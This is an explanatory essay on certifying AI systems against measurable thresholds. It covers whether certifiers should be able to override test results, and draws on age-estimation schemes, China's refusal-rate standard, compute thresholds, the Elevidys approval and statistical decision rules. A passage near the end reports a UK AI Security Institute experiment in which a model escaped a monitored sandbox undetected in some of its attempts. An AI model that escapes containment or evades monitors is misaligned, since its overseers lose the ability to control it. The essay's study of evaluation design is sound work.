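# Independence of Bodies That Certify AI Systems Against Measurable Thresholds

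## What does it mean to certify an AI system against a measurable threshold?

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets requirements set beforehand. Electrical goods, aircraft parts and organic food carry certificates, and since at least 2020 some AI systems have too. Some requirements are numerical. For example, an age check that scans faces must classify at least 95% of test subjects correctly. A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that a measured result must reach or stay under. The tester is the body that runs the measurement, and the certifier, which may also do the testing, decides whether the system receives a certificate.

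Measuring a system and deciding whether to certify it are separate acts, so the decision can contradict the measurement. A certifier overrides the result if it certifies a system that missed the threshold or refuses to certify one that met it. Whether certifiers should have that freedom depends partly on who measures and who decides in practice.

### One certificate from start to finish

Shops and websites use machine-learning software that estimates a person's age from a photograph to keep minors away from alcohol, gambling or pornography. In the UK, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) sets out how such a product earns a certificate. The company that owns the scheme sets the thresholds, at four levels.

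| Level | Minimum accuracy | Minimum test group | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 30 people | Low-risk uses |
| Effective | 90% | 300 people in one demographic group | Moderate-risk uses |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 people in each of at least three skin tones and both genders | High-risk uses |
| Strict | 99% | 3,000 people across several demographic groups and environments | Very high-risk uses |

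The developer first writes a "practice statement", a public claim about what the system does, where, and at which level. The certifier checks the paperwork and approves a test plan, which must state the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Testers, who must be independent of the system, then measure it. They may work for the certifier or for an outside laboratory. In a second audit, the certifier compares the reported results with the raw data and logs, and repeats some tests where it can. After an evaluation review, the certifier makes the certification decision, even when another firm did the measuring. A certificate lasts three years at most, with an audit every year, and the developer must report any major change to the system within 30 days.

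The Age Check Certification Scheme states on its website that it does not certify systems itself, and that certifiers do this, authorised laboratories do the testing, and a public registry lists the certificates. The certifiers need accreditation, a higher body's formal recognition that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for AVID Certification Services covers age estimation under the scheme's older 2020 rules. Retailers and websites rely on the result, usually without seeing the test data.

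The roles look less separate in practice than on paper. UKAS lists AVID at Unit 321B of Broadstone Mill in Stockport, and *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)*, a register entry from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the same unit as the scheme owner's address. A shared address does not prove common ownership, let alone influence over a decision, but a relying party could reasonably ask about it.

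A certification decision can add judgement to a measurement, as an early certificate under the scheme shows. In 2020 the British firm Yoti had its software tested on whether it could recognise an 18-year-old as under 25, and Biometric Update's *Yoti's AI-powered age estimation software earns independent certification* reported reliability of up to 98.86%. The certification officer granted the certificate on condition that Yoti fix an uncertainty setting at 4.6 years, and excluded uses that the test had not covered. The officer accepted the result but limited the certificate to the conditions under which it held.

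### Evaluation, audit and certification

People in the AI field use these three words loosely, and a buyer who confuses them can end up with much less assurance than expected.

An evaluation only produces a result. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots by the share of their responses that violate its safety rules. These grades are useful to buyers, but they are not certificates. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. A model's grade could therefore change because MLCommons picked a new reference system, without any change to the model.

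An audit covers more than certification against a measurable threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing of the most capable models as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors would use test results, but they would also read governance records and interview staff, and they might produce a long list of findings without a pass-or-fail verdict.

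The usual definitions of certification and attestation come from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces them in its glossary. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. According to its *Attestation*, to attest is to issue a statement, "based on a decision", that a thing has fulfilled specified requirements. A certifier therefore does more than pass on the laboratory's result, because it must also decide whether the requirements have been met. The definitions don't specify how much discretion the certifier has in making that decision once it has the result.

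One body sometimes fills several of these roles. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a single startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm to join, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's controls, help the client close them, and then test the result before the auditor assesses the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls. Under the age-check scheme, by contrast, the first audit must confirm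 that the certifier has no consultancy relationship with the client.

AIUC's founders reply, according to Zeltser, that a company that insures the agents it certifies loses money when it certifies a bad one. This is a real incentive to test honestly, but it applies only to harm the insurer has to pay for, which excludes harm to people who never make a claim.

### What makes a threshold measurable from outside

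A threshold is externally measurable if an outsider could repeat the measurement and get the same answer, within a known margin of error. To do that, the outsider needs a defined quantity and a published method for measuring it.

"Accuracy" is undefined by itself. For an age check, it could mean the share of people placed on the correct side of 18 or the average error in years. Even when the measure is well defined, the result depends on the test method. Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows shows further accuracy gain* gave Yoti's average error for 18-year-olds as 1.05 years in the scheme's test, and attributed the difference from results at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to the use of mobile-phone pictures. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes government testing on visa photographs in which the average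 error fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. The 1.05 and 3.1 figures cover different ages and different pictures, so both can be right. A certificate that gives an error figure without describing the photographs would be almost useless for comparing products.

The age-check scheme has fairly detailed requirements for making tests reproducible. Testers must record the datasets, random seeds, software version and test environment, and the test plan must fix the thresholds and stopping rules in advance. However, a drafting error gives the "Effective" level two accuracy figures, 95% in a worked example and 90% in the definition. A certifier who could choose between them would have discretion that nobody intended.

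By contrast, repeating a measurement cannot settle whether a system's "risk is acceptable". Two experts can agree on every figure in the same test reports and still disagree about this, because one gives more weight to rare disasters. Much of what an auditor might examine requires similar judgment. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors consider addiction to AI products, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, and would let them define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's. An audit tied to one number fixed in advance covers less, but other people can check it.

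A numerical scheme still involves judgement, because somebody chose a threshold of 95% rather than 97%. But that person chose it before seeing any client's score.

### Refusal rates in China, compute in Europe and California

China has one of the fullest sets of numerical thresholds for chatbots. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and has people read the answers. The tester also runs keyword filters and classifier models over the answers to at least 1,000 questions. The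 model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, with at least 300 questions in each sample. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and customs, so a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject will fail.

The standard also contains a decision rule, which turns a measured result into a pass or a fail. The verdict for a section is "compliant" if the model and its paperwork meet every expected result in that section, and "non-compliant" otherwise. The 90% figure is in the main text, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

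The companies that provide the service are responsible for testing it, and they must organise in-house safety assessments again after important updates. The standard also serves as a reference for government departments and third-party evaluators, who could follow the same procedure. Its predecessor of February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, likewise addressed providers carrying out safety assessments. The usual tester therefore seems to be the company selling the product. An outsider would have difficulty repeating the company's work because the standard sets the size and coverage of the question bank, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, but leaves the wording to whoever builds it. As a result, two testers could both follow the instructions faithfully and report different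 rates.

The best-known thresholds in Western AI law are based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A 2023 federal executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government.

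A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a standard language model at about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Developers take on legal duties when a model crosses either threshold, but they don't receive a certificate for staying below it.

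Lawmakers use computing power as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Both relationships are imperfect. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a capable model with good safeguards can be safer than a weak model with none. A score on a test of hacking skill, for example, measures risk more directly, but it still measures what a model could do and not what people will do with it. The computing power figure is also hard for outsiders to reproduce because the exact number is in the developer's own records.

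The 90% rule in the Chinese standard more directly measures hazards as the Chinese authorities define them, but on test questions rather than in daily use. The 5% ceiling on refusals measures excessive caution, not danger, and it stops a provider from passing the safety tests with a model that refuses everything.

Age-check accuracy is also closely related to the harm, but software that let everybody through would still score 95% on a test group of 285 adults and 15 children. The age-check scheme therefore also requires testers to analyse errors in each direction. Biometric Update's *Paravision age estimation aces Challenge 25 test in ACCS evaluation* reported that one product had not wrongly placed any test subject above 25. That result is a better indicator of the risk to minors than the product's average error of 1.37 years. Certifiers have more reason to look beyond a number when it is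 less closely related to the harm that people care about.

### Independence of money, of access and of the decision

A certifier may be independent because its income does not depend on pleasing the client, because it can see evidence the client did not select, or because nobody else can dictate its decisions. It can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A university group that tests a chatbot through the public website does not depend on the developer for income, but it sees only what any customer sees. An audit firm on a yearly contract may read every training log and still worry about renewal. A government laboratory might have public funding and full access but no say in whether the product goes on sale.

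Brundage and colleagues make proposals on money, access and the auditor's decision. They call for disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for staff who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that keep a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, in proportion to the assurance they are meant to give. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not unduly influence the conclusions.

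Published work on AI audits mostly falls short of this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits of how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, though the review gives no exact count. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and developers of the audited system took part in 46.6%. Only 44.8% of the documents used the word "auditor", often without stating whether that person came from inside or outside the company. Pass-or-fail or similar discrete outcomes were reported in 34.5% of the documents, and standards or certifications in only two (3.4%).

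These figures describe published research more than industry practice. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The database searches date from November 2024, before most of the certificates and laws discussed here, and they favoured academic outlets. The review also excluded audits of a single model. Still, Davis and colleagues point out that the people with access to the datasets and model parameters are mostly insiders, so insiders end up doing the audit. The same would apply in commercial work. Where it happens, outsiders' lack of access makes the audit less independent, regardless of who pays for it.

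Independence of the decision is the most awkward of the three, because a certifier can be independent of other parties and also of the test result. Under the age-check scheme, only the certifier can make the decision, not the client or an outside laboratory. This may also allow the certifier to depart from the laboratory's result. A rule that bound the certifier to the threshold would protect it against clients who plead for exceptions, but would also stop it from refusing a system that passed the test and still looked dangerous.

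## Why should a certifier be unable to override the measurements?

Hospitals and schools that buy AI software can rarely test it, so they rely on certificates. A certificate is useful only if systems that breach the threshold are less likely to get one. If a certifier approved every applicant, buyers would learn nothing from its certificates, however careful the testing had been. Each time a certifier approves a system that failed, buyers can learn a little less from its certificates.

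The power to make exceptions also gives applicants something to lobby for. Suppose that fixing a failed system would cost its developer $2 million, and that spending $200,000 on lawyers and consultants would give it some chance of a waiver, meaning a certificate despite the failed test. If delay costs little, the developer should seek the waiver first whenever that chance is above 10%. If the certifier cannot grant waivers, that money would be wasted and the developer might as well fix the system.

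If a certifier could override the measurements, outsiders would have trouble telling an honest exception for an unfair test from a favour to a client. Both would leave a failing score, a certificate and a plausible explanation on record, so sensible buyers would discount both. If the certifier didn't publish its exceptions, buyers would have to discount every certificate it issued, including those of developers who passed.

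### Rules, discretion and interested advice

This can happen even when the certifier isn't corrupt. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a well-meaning official who makes the best choice in every case can end up with worse results than one who follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people believe the government will never pay for flood defences there, they stay away. But once houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people build because they foresee this.

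By the time an AI system fails its test, a hospital may have signed the contract and trained its staff, and refusing certification would hurt patients. A waiver may then be the certifier's best choice. But developers who expect waivers have less reason to fix their systems before the test, so more systems fail and more hospitals need waivers. This argument applies only to exceptions that developers can anticipate. A waiver after a power cut at the laboratory, for example, would not change anyone's behaviour.

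In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser faces no penalty for misleading advice, and the decision-maker cannot check it. They found that the adviser can credibly communicate only rough categories, which get rougher as the two parties' interests diverge. In their main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which the decision-maker wants to match, while the adviser wants a decision that is higher by *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot credibly say anything about the number.

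A developer that asks for a waiver is this kind of adviser, because any developer whose system failed wants the certifier to believe that the test was unfair. A certifier with discretion also advises the public, and its fees may give it a reason to prefer approval. But the model applies only to claims that nobody can check. If a developer produces logs showing that the laboratory tested the wrong version of the software, the certifier can verify them, and the developer's motives no longer matter much. Any exceptions should therefore depend on evidence that the certifier can verify.

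### What waivers do to a thousand systems

A hypothetical example shows how quickly waivers can make a certificate less reliable. Of 1,000 systems, 200 breach the threshold and 800 comply. The test is good but imperfect. It fails 180 of the 200 breaching systems but also 40 of the 800 compliant ones.

| What the certifier does with the 220 failures | Systems certified | Of these, in breach | Share in breach | Compliant systems refused |
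|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | 780 | 20 | 2.6% | 40 |
| Waives half at random | 890 | 110 | 12.4% | 20 |
| Waives those that pass a second look, which is right 90% of the time | 834 | 38 | 4.6% | 4 |
| Waives all of them | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |

Random waivers do so much damage because 82% of the failed systems really are in breach. Waiving half of the failures certifies 90 more systems that are in breach and only 20 that comply.

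The third row is a fairer test of discretion than a coin flip, which no certifier would use. The certifier re-examines each failed system and judges it correctly nine times out of ten. Clearing 36 of the 40 compliant systems is a real benefit, but the certifier also clears 18 breaching ones, which nearly doubles the share of certified systems in breach. Even a skilled certifier makes the certificate less reliable, because most of the systems it re-examines are in breach.

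Among developers whose systems fail, those who ask for waivers may also be more likely to have a system that breaches the threshold. If errors in repeat tests are independent, a compliant system that failed has a 95% chance of passing a retest, so its developer can ask for one. A breaching system has a 10% chance, so its developer has more to gain from a waiver.

### The case for discretion

A lower share of bad systems is not the only thing that matters, because wrong refusals do harm too. Call the cost of a wrong certificate *C*, the cost of a wrong refusal *D*, and the probability that a failed system really is in breach *p*. A waiver has an expected cost of *pC*, and a refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The waiver is therefore better when

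*p* < *D* / (*C* + *D*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the certifier should waive whenever a breach is less likely than not. If a wrong certificate does ten times as much harm as the other error, the certifier should waive only when *p* is below 9%. In the third row of the table, 18 of the 54 waived systems are in breach, so *p* is one third, and a ban on waivers would do more harm than good if *C* is less than twice *D*.

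The argument for letting a certifier override the measurements is serious. A certifier often knows things that the test didn't measure, and a binding rule forces it to ignore them. The people who set the threshold may have done so years earlier, without having seen anything like the product. Wrongly refusing a certificate can harm people just as wrongly granting one can, for example if a rural clinic goes without a screening tool that would have caught cancers. The harm from a refusal is also harder to notice, since nobody investigates a diagnosis that an unavailable product would have made.

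The condition is hard to apply because the certifier has to estimate *p* itself, largely from what the applicant tells it. The applicant also describes *D* to it in person, while *C* falls mostly on strangers. A certifier that underestimates *p* or *C* will grant too many waivers even if it follows the formula in good faith.

The formula also treats each case in isolation, so it leaves out the problem that Kydland and Prescott identified. Suppose developers come to expect the careful second look and do less work beforehand, so 300 of the 1,000 systems are in breach instead of 200. The certifier would then approve about 754 systems, of which 57 (7.6%) would be in breach. That is almost three times the number of wrong certificates under a strict rule, even though every waiver might have satisfied the condition.

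### A real override: the gene therapy Elevidys

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, has published detailed records of an override involving Elevidys. Sarepta Therapeutics makes this one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. The therapy delivers a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin, the muscle protein that patients lack.

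The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023, for children of four and five who could still walk. An early trial had missed its main goal, and Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys* reported that the agency's reviewers recommended refusal because they found the evidence from this age group insufficient. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them, according to BioPharma Dive. The approval was "accelerated", meaning it rested on a laboratory measure that seemed reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of shortened dystrophin in muscle. A larger trial was supposed to confirm that patients benefited.

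That trial randomly assigned 63 boys aged four to seven to the drug and 62 to a placebo. Its main measure was a score for movements such as standing and walking. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.57 points and the placebo group 1.92, a difference of 0.65 points (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 1.74). The *p*-value was 0.24, so a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The trial plan required a *p*-value below 0.05. Its designers had hoped for a difference of 2.2 points.

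The treated boys did better on several secondary measures. Relative to the placebo group, their time to rise from the floor improved by 0.64 seconds and their time over ten metres by 0.42 seconds. The two groups showed no clear difference over 100 metres.

In FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, Lola Fashoyin-Aje, the director of clinical evaluation, agreed with the clinical, pharmacology and statistical reviewers that the agency should not approve the application. The trial had formally tested only its main measure, and if researchers check enough other measures without a stricter standard for each, some will look good by chance. Only a quarter of the boys had data on the shortened protein, and these data did not show that more of it meant better movement. For patients who could no longer walk, the company had results from only eight people, in a study with no control group.

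In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks accepted that the trial had missed its goal but found the other evidence "compelling". The FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs based on time to rise from the floor or time to climb four stairs, and Elevidys had improved both. These gains exceeded a published estimate of the smallest change that matters to patients. Marks also cited the biology of the disease and the lack of alternatives. A partial effect might determine whether a boy could still climb stairs, and muscle function that patients lost while waiting might never return.

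Marks had a reasonable statistical case. A crude correction for testing ten measures, the main one and nine secondary ones, would lower the required *p*-value from 0.05 to 0.005. The results for rising from the floor (0.0025) and for the ten-metre test (0.0048) would both pass. But the trial's designers hadn't chosen that rule in advance, and anyone who chooses a correction after seeing the results can choose a convenient one. The two sides also used different parts of the protein data. Marks pointed to a moderate correlation with ten-metre and stair-climbing times, while Fashoyin-Aje looked at the main score and time to rise, where the data did not establish a link.

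In June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Marks broke no rule. US law requires "substantial evidence of effectiveness" but does not specify a *p*-value, and Marks's memo cites a study of other drugs that the FDA approved after their trials missed their main goals. Neither memo contains any sign of improper influence. Still, the sequence resembles the flood plain case. The agency first approved the drug on the understanding that a trial would confirm its benefit, then widened the approval after the trial missed its goal.

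The override also made the disagreement harder to settle. Fashoyin-Aje would have explored another trial in the patients most likely to benefit, and wrote that broad approval made this "highly infeasible". Few families would risk getting a placebo in a trial when they can get the real drug.

In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. The FDA also investigated the death of a patient who had received an experimental gene therapy from the same company. In July the agency asked Sarepta to stop distributing Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused (Becker's Hospital Review, *Sarepta to continue shipping gene therapy despite patient deaths*, 2025), but it paused shipments within days (AABB, *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*). That November, the FDA (2025) announced its most prominent type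 of warning for the label, withdrew the approval for patients who cannot walk, and required a safety study of 200 patients.

Marks and the reviewers disagreed about whether the drug worked, but they agreed on its safety, and Fashoyin-Aje called the known risks acceptable. The deaths therefore do not prove the reviewers right. A refusal in 2024 might not have prevented both deaths, because the reports of fatal liver failure came from both a clinical trial and ordinary use. But the override did expose more patients to the drug's unknown risks, and Marks acknowledged that safety data for this group were limited.

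Later results for boys who can walk look better for Marks. Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Announces Positive Topline Three-Year EMBARK Results* (2026) reported that after three years, 52 treated boys scored 4.39 points higher on the main measure than a comparison group of 73 untreated patients. The untreated patients came from other studies. The trial's placebo group had received the drug in the second year, as planned, so no randomised comparison remained. The company matched the groups on factors including age, steroid use and starting ability, but it couldn't match them on unrecorded differences. The results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a successful trial would have been.

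The position of patients who cannot walk is still unsettled. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026) describes a study of about 25 such patients, who also take the drug sirolimus as a precaution. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects 12-week data in early 2027. It also reported $98.1 million in Elevidys sales for the second quarter of 2026, after the approval had narrowed. An applicant with that much at stake has both the motive and the money to argue at length for an exception.

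The Elevidys case therefore shows that a conscientious official can override a failed test for serious reasons, and that two years later outsiders who can read both sides' memos may still be unable to say whether the override was right. One case can't show that overrides usually turn out badly, and the FDA does not give every Duchenne drug the benefit of the doubt. In November 2026 it followed outside experts' advice and refused a cell therapy from another company, Capricor, as pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* reported.

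### What if the test is wrong?

The best objection to binding the certifier to test results is that tests can be flawed. A laboratory may fail a good product because it used mislabelled data, or a test may miss a hazard that nobody had thought of when the test was written. A certifier bound by the result would then knowingly make the wrong decision. At least three remedies avoid giving the certifier a general power to waive failures, but each has drawbacks.

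Written rules can list the faults that invalidate a test, such as the wrong software version, corrupted data or a departure from the test plan. If one occurs, the certifier cancels the result and orders a new test, and the new result counts. Unlike with a waiver, the system still needs a passing score to be certified.

The rules have to be strict because unlimited repeats amount to waivers. In the example of 1,000 systems, suppose every developer that fails may try once more without giving a reason. If errors are independent, 38 of the 40 compliant systems that failed would pass, along with 18 of the 180 breaching ones. The share of certified systems in breach would rise to 4.5%, about the same as with the careful second look. A breaching system that could take the test seven times would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. The certifier should therefore require proof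 of a listed fault before allowing a repeat, and it should void passes on the same grounds as failures. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the score would decide whether the fault occurred.

Voiding the result would not have helped Elevidys, because neither memo identifies a fault in how the company ran the trial. Marks in effect complained that the trial's main measure had missed a benefit that other measures detected.

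**The threshold can change, but only for future cases.** If the threshold or the measure is wrong, the body that sets it can publish a new one, and everyone can apply again under the same terms, including those who failed before. Companies can still lobby, but they have to do it in the open, and any lower threshold they win also applies to their competitors. For Elevidys, this would have meant a new trial with time to rise from the floor as its main measure, which is close to what Fashoyin-Aje had in mind.

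The obvious drawback is delay. A new trial takes years, and a boy with Duchenne may lose the ability to walk in the meantime. Most AI products could be retested under a new threshold far more quickly, so waiting usually does much less harm. Delay is a bigger problem when the old threshold was too lenient. A certificate under the British age-check scheme can last three years, so if a new threshold applied only to future certifications, dangerous systems could stay certified for most of that time. The scheme would need a separate power to suspend certificates.

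A certifier should be able to override the measurements only to refuse certification. Suppose an age-check product passes its accuracy test, but the certifier notices that a child can fool it by holding up a photograph of an adult, and no threshold covers this. The certifier could refuse this product, but it could not certify one that failed the test. Buyers can still be sure that every certified system passed, and a developer whose system failed gains nothing by lobbying the certifier.

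This protection harms some applicants. In the example, suppose the certifier reviews all 780 systems that passed and again judges nine out of ten correctly. It would catch 18 of the 20 breaching systems, reducing the share of certified systems in breach from 2.6% to 0.3%. But it would also refuse 76 compliant systems that had passed, raising the total number of compliant systems refused from 40 to 116. The extra review is worthwhile only if a wrong certificate does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That may be true of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it is less likely for a customer-service chatbot.

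A certifier that can refuse systems that pass may also do so too often, because the public will blame it for approving a dangerous product but will seldom hear that it refused a safe one. Competitors would have a reason to lobby for refusals. A certifier could hint at a refusal to make a client buy more of its services. If developers can't trust that a pass will lead to a certificate, they have less reason to invest in passing. Small companies would suffer most, since they are less able to survive a long dispute.

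Procedural limits can reduce these problems. The scheme could require the certifier to name the hazard in writing, give the applicant evidence it can check, and decide by a deadline, and could let the applicant appeal to a different body. A refusal could also lapse unless the scheme turns the hazard into a test for all applicants within, say, six months. The certifier could then respond quickly to a new danger, but couldn't keep one company out indefinitely on its own judgement.

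Even with all three arrangements, a good system will sometimes fail a properly run test against a threshold that later turns out to be too strict, and its developer will have to wait. That delay is a serious harm for a treatment for a fatal disease, and perhaps for some medical AI. For an age check or a chatbot, the main loss is usually some months of sales, and a certificate that buyers can trust is probably worth more than that.

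## How should an uncertain measurement be turned into a pass or a fail?

A certifier that cannot waive a failed result may still be able to influence the result. Changing the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts or the statistic can move a system across the threshold, so a certifier that chooses them can help a client pass by making the test easier.

One such choice is whether to count runs in which a model refuses the task. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the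 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the rate was about 16%. If a certificate required a rate below 20%, the model would pass only if refusals were included. Excluding them makes sense if an attacker could get round them, and including them makes sense if the certificate is about ordinary use.

The number of attempts matters just as much. One common statistic, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of single attempts, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It would meet a 5% ceiling on the single-attempt success rate but far exceed the same ceiling on pass@10.

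The choice of curve can also change the result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable ways of fitting a curve to the same results would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The same alternatives would raise the estimated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by up to 100%.

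An honest expert could defend any of these choices, so a biased choice would be hard to spot. The scheme should therefore fix the whole decision rule, including the statistic and the treatment of refusals, and have the tester register it before anyone knows the result.

AI testers have only partly agreed on how to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, guidance from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union for outside testers. It covers how to design and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, so it lacks the rules that older industries have for turning a score into a verdict. It also excludes refusal testing, which several existing thresholds depend on.

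### Decision rules and guard bands

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to take measurement uncertainty into account. UKAS, the British accreditation body, tells laboratories in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) to agree the decision rule with the customer, and calls a verdict that ignores uncertainty "worthless". Some customers still ask laboratories to ignore it. In UKAS's example, a thread must hold a load of 10 newtons, and the laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons. The laboratory replies that it cannot ignore the uncertainty and offers to test at 10.1 newtons instead.

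The standard guide to the mathematics is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprinted as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes false acceptance, which is passing an item that breaches the limit, from false rejection, which is failing an item that complies. If the laboratory simply compares the measured value with the limit, an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it.

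A guard band lowers the risk of false acceptance but raises the risk of false rejection. Suppose a medicine must stay at or below 4.0 °C and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 °C, with 95% confidence. A laboratory that accepts only readings of 3.7 °C or less has a guard band of 0.3 °C. Its risk of false acceptance is at most 2.5%, but it will also reject more medicine that was cold enough.

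The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In one of the guide's examples, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. The burden of proof is on the police here, whereas in the medicine example it is on the supplier. According to OIML, choosing these limits is a business or policy decision. A laboratory has no special expertise in how many bad products the public should tolerate, so the scheme's owner or a regulator should make the choice openly.

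### A worked example with 400 trials

Suppose an AI system must have a failure rate below 5%, and the decision rule requires the tester to show this with 95% confidence in 400 independent trials. The tester counts the failures, *x*, and calculates an upper bound, the value of *p* for which

Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> C(400, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>400−*i*</sup> = 0.05.

The left side is the probability of seeing *x* or fewer failures if the true rate is *p*. With 12 failures (3.0%), the bound is about 4.8%, so the system passes. With 14 failures (3.5%), the bound is about 5.4%, so the system fails even though its measured rate is well under the threshold.

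The rule must also name the formula, because the choice can change the result. With thirteen failures, the exact method above gives a bound of 5.1%, which is a fail, while a common textbook approximation gives 4.7%, which is a pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing if fewer than 20 failures are allowed | Chance of passing if at most 12 are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 94% |
| 3% | 98% | 58% |
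| 4% | 82% | 19% |
| 5% | 47% | 4% |
| 6% | 17% | under 1% |

The middle column compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, and the last column uses the guard band. The guard band nearly eliminates false acceptances, but a system with a true rate of 3% would fail 42% of the time. Its developer can reduce that risk by paying for a larger test. With 1,600 trials, the rule allows up to 65 failures (4.1%), and a system with a true rate of 3% would pass more than 99% of the time.

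Small tests need very wide guard bands. The lowest level of the British age-check scheme requires 80% accuracy on at least 30 people. A score of 24 out of 30 is 80%, but showing with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is above 80% would take 28 correct answers.

All these figures assume independent trials, and AI tests often break that assumption. If the tester asks 40 questions ten times each, the model will tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 400 answers contain about as much information as 73 independent ones. With a sample that small, a single failure would rule out a pass. The decision rule should therefore account for the number of questions as well as the number of answers.

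### Repeated attempts

A developer that fails will want to try again. If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each test and only its best result counts, its chance of passing at least once in five independent tries is

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 22.6%.

The same arithmetic applies when a tester tries five prompts, graders or scoring methods and reports the most favorable result, even if the tester doesn't think of this as repeating the test. The increase is smaller if the five results are correlated.

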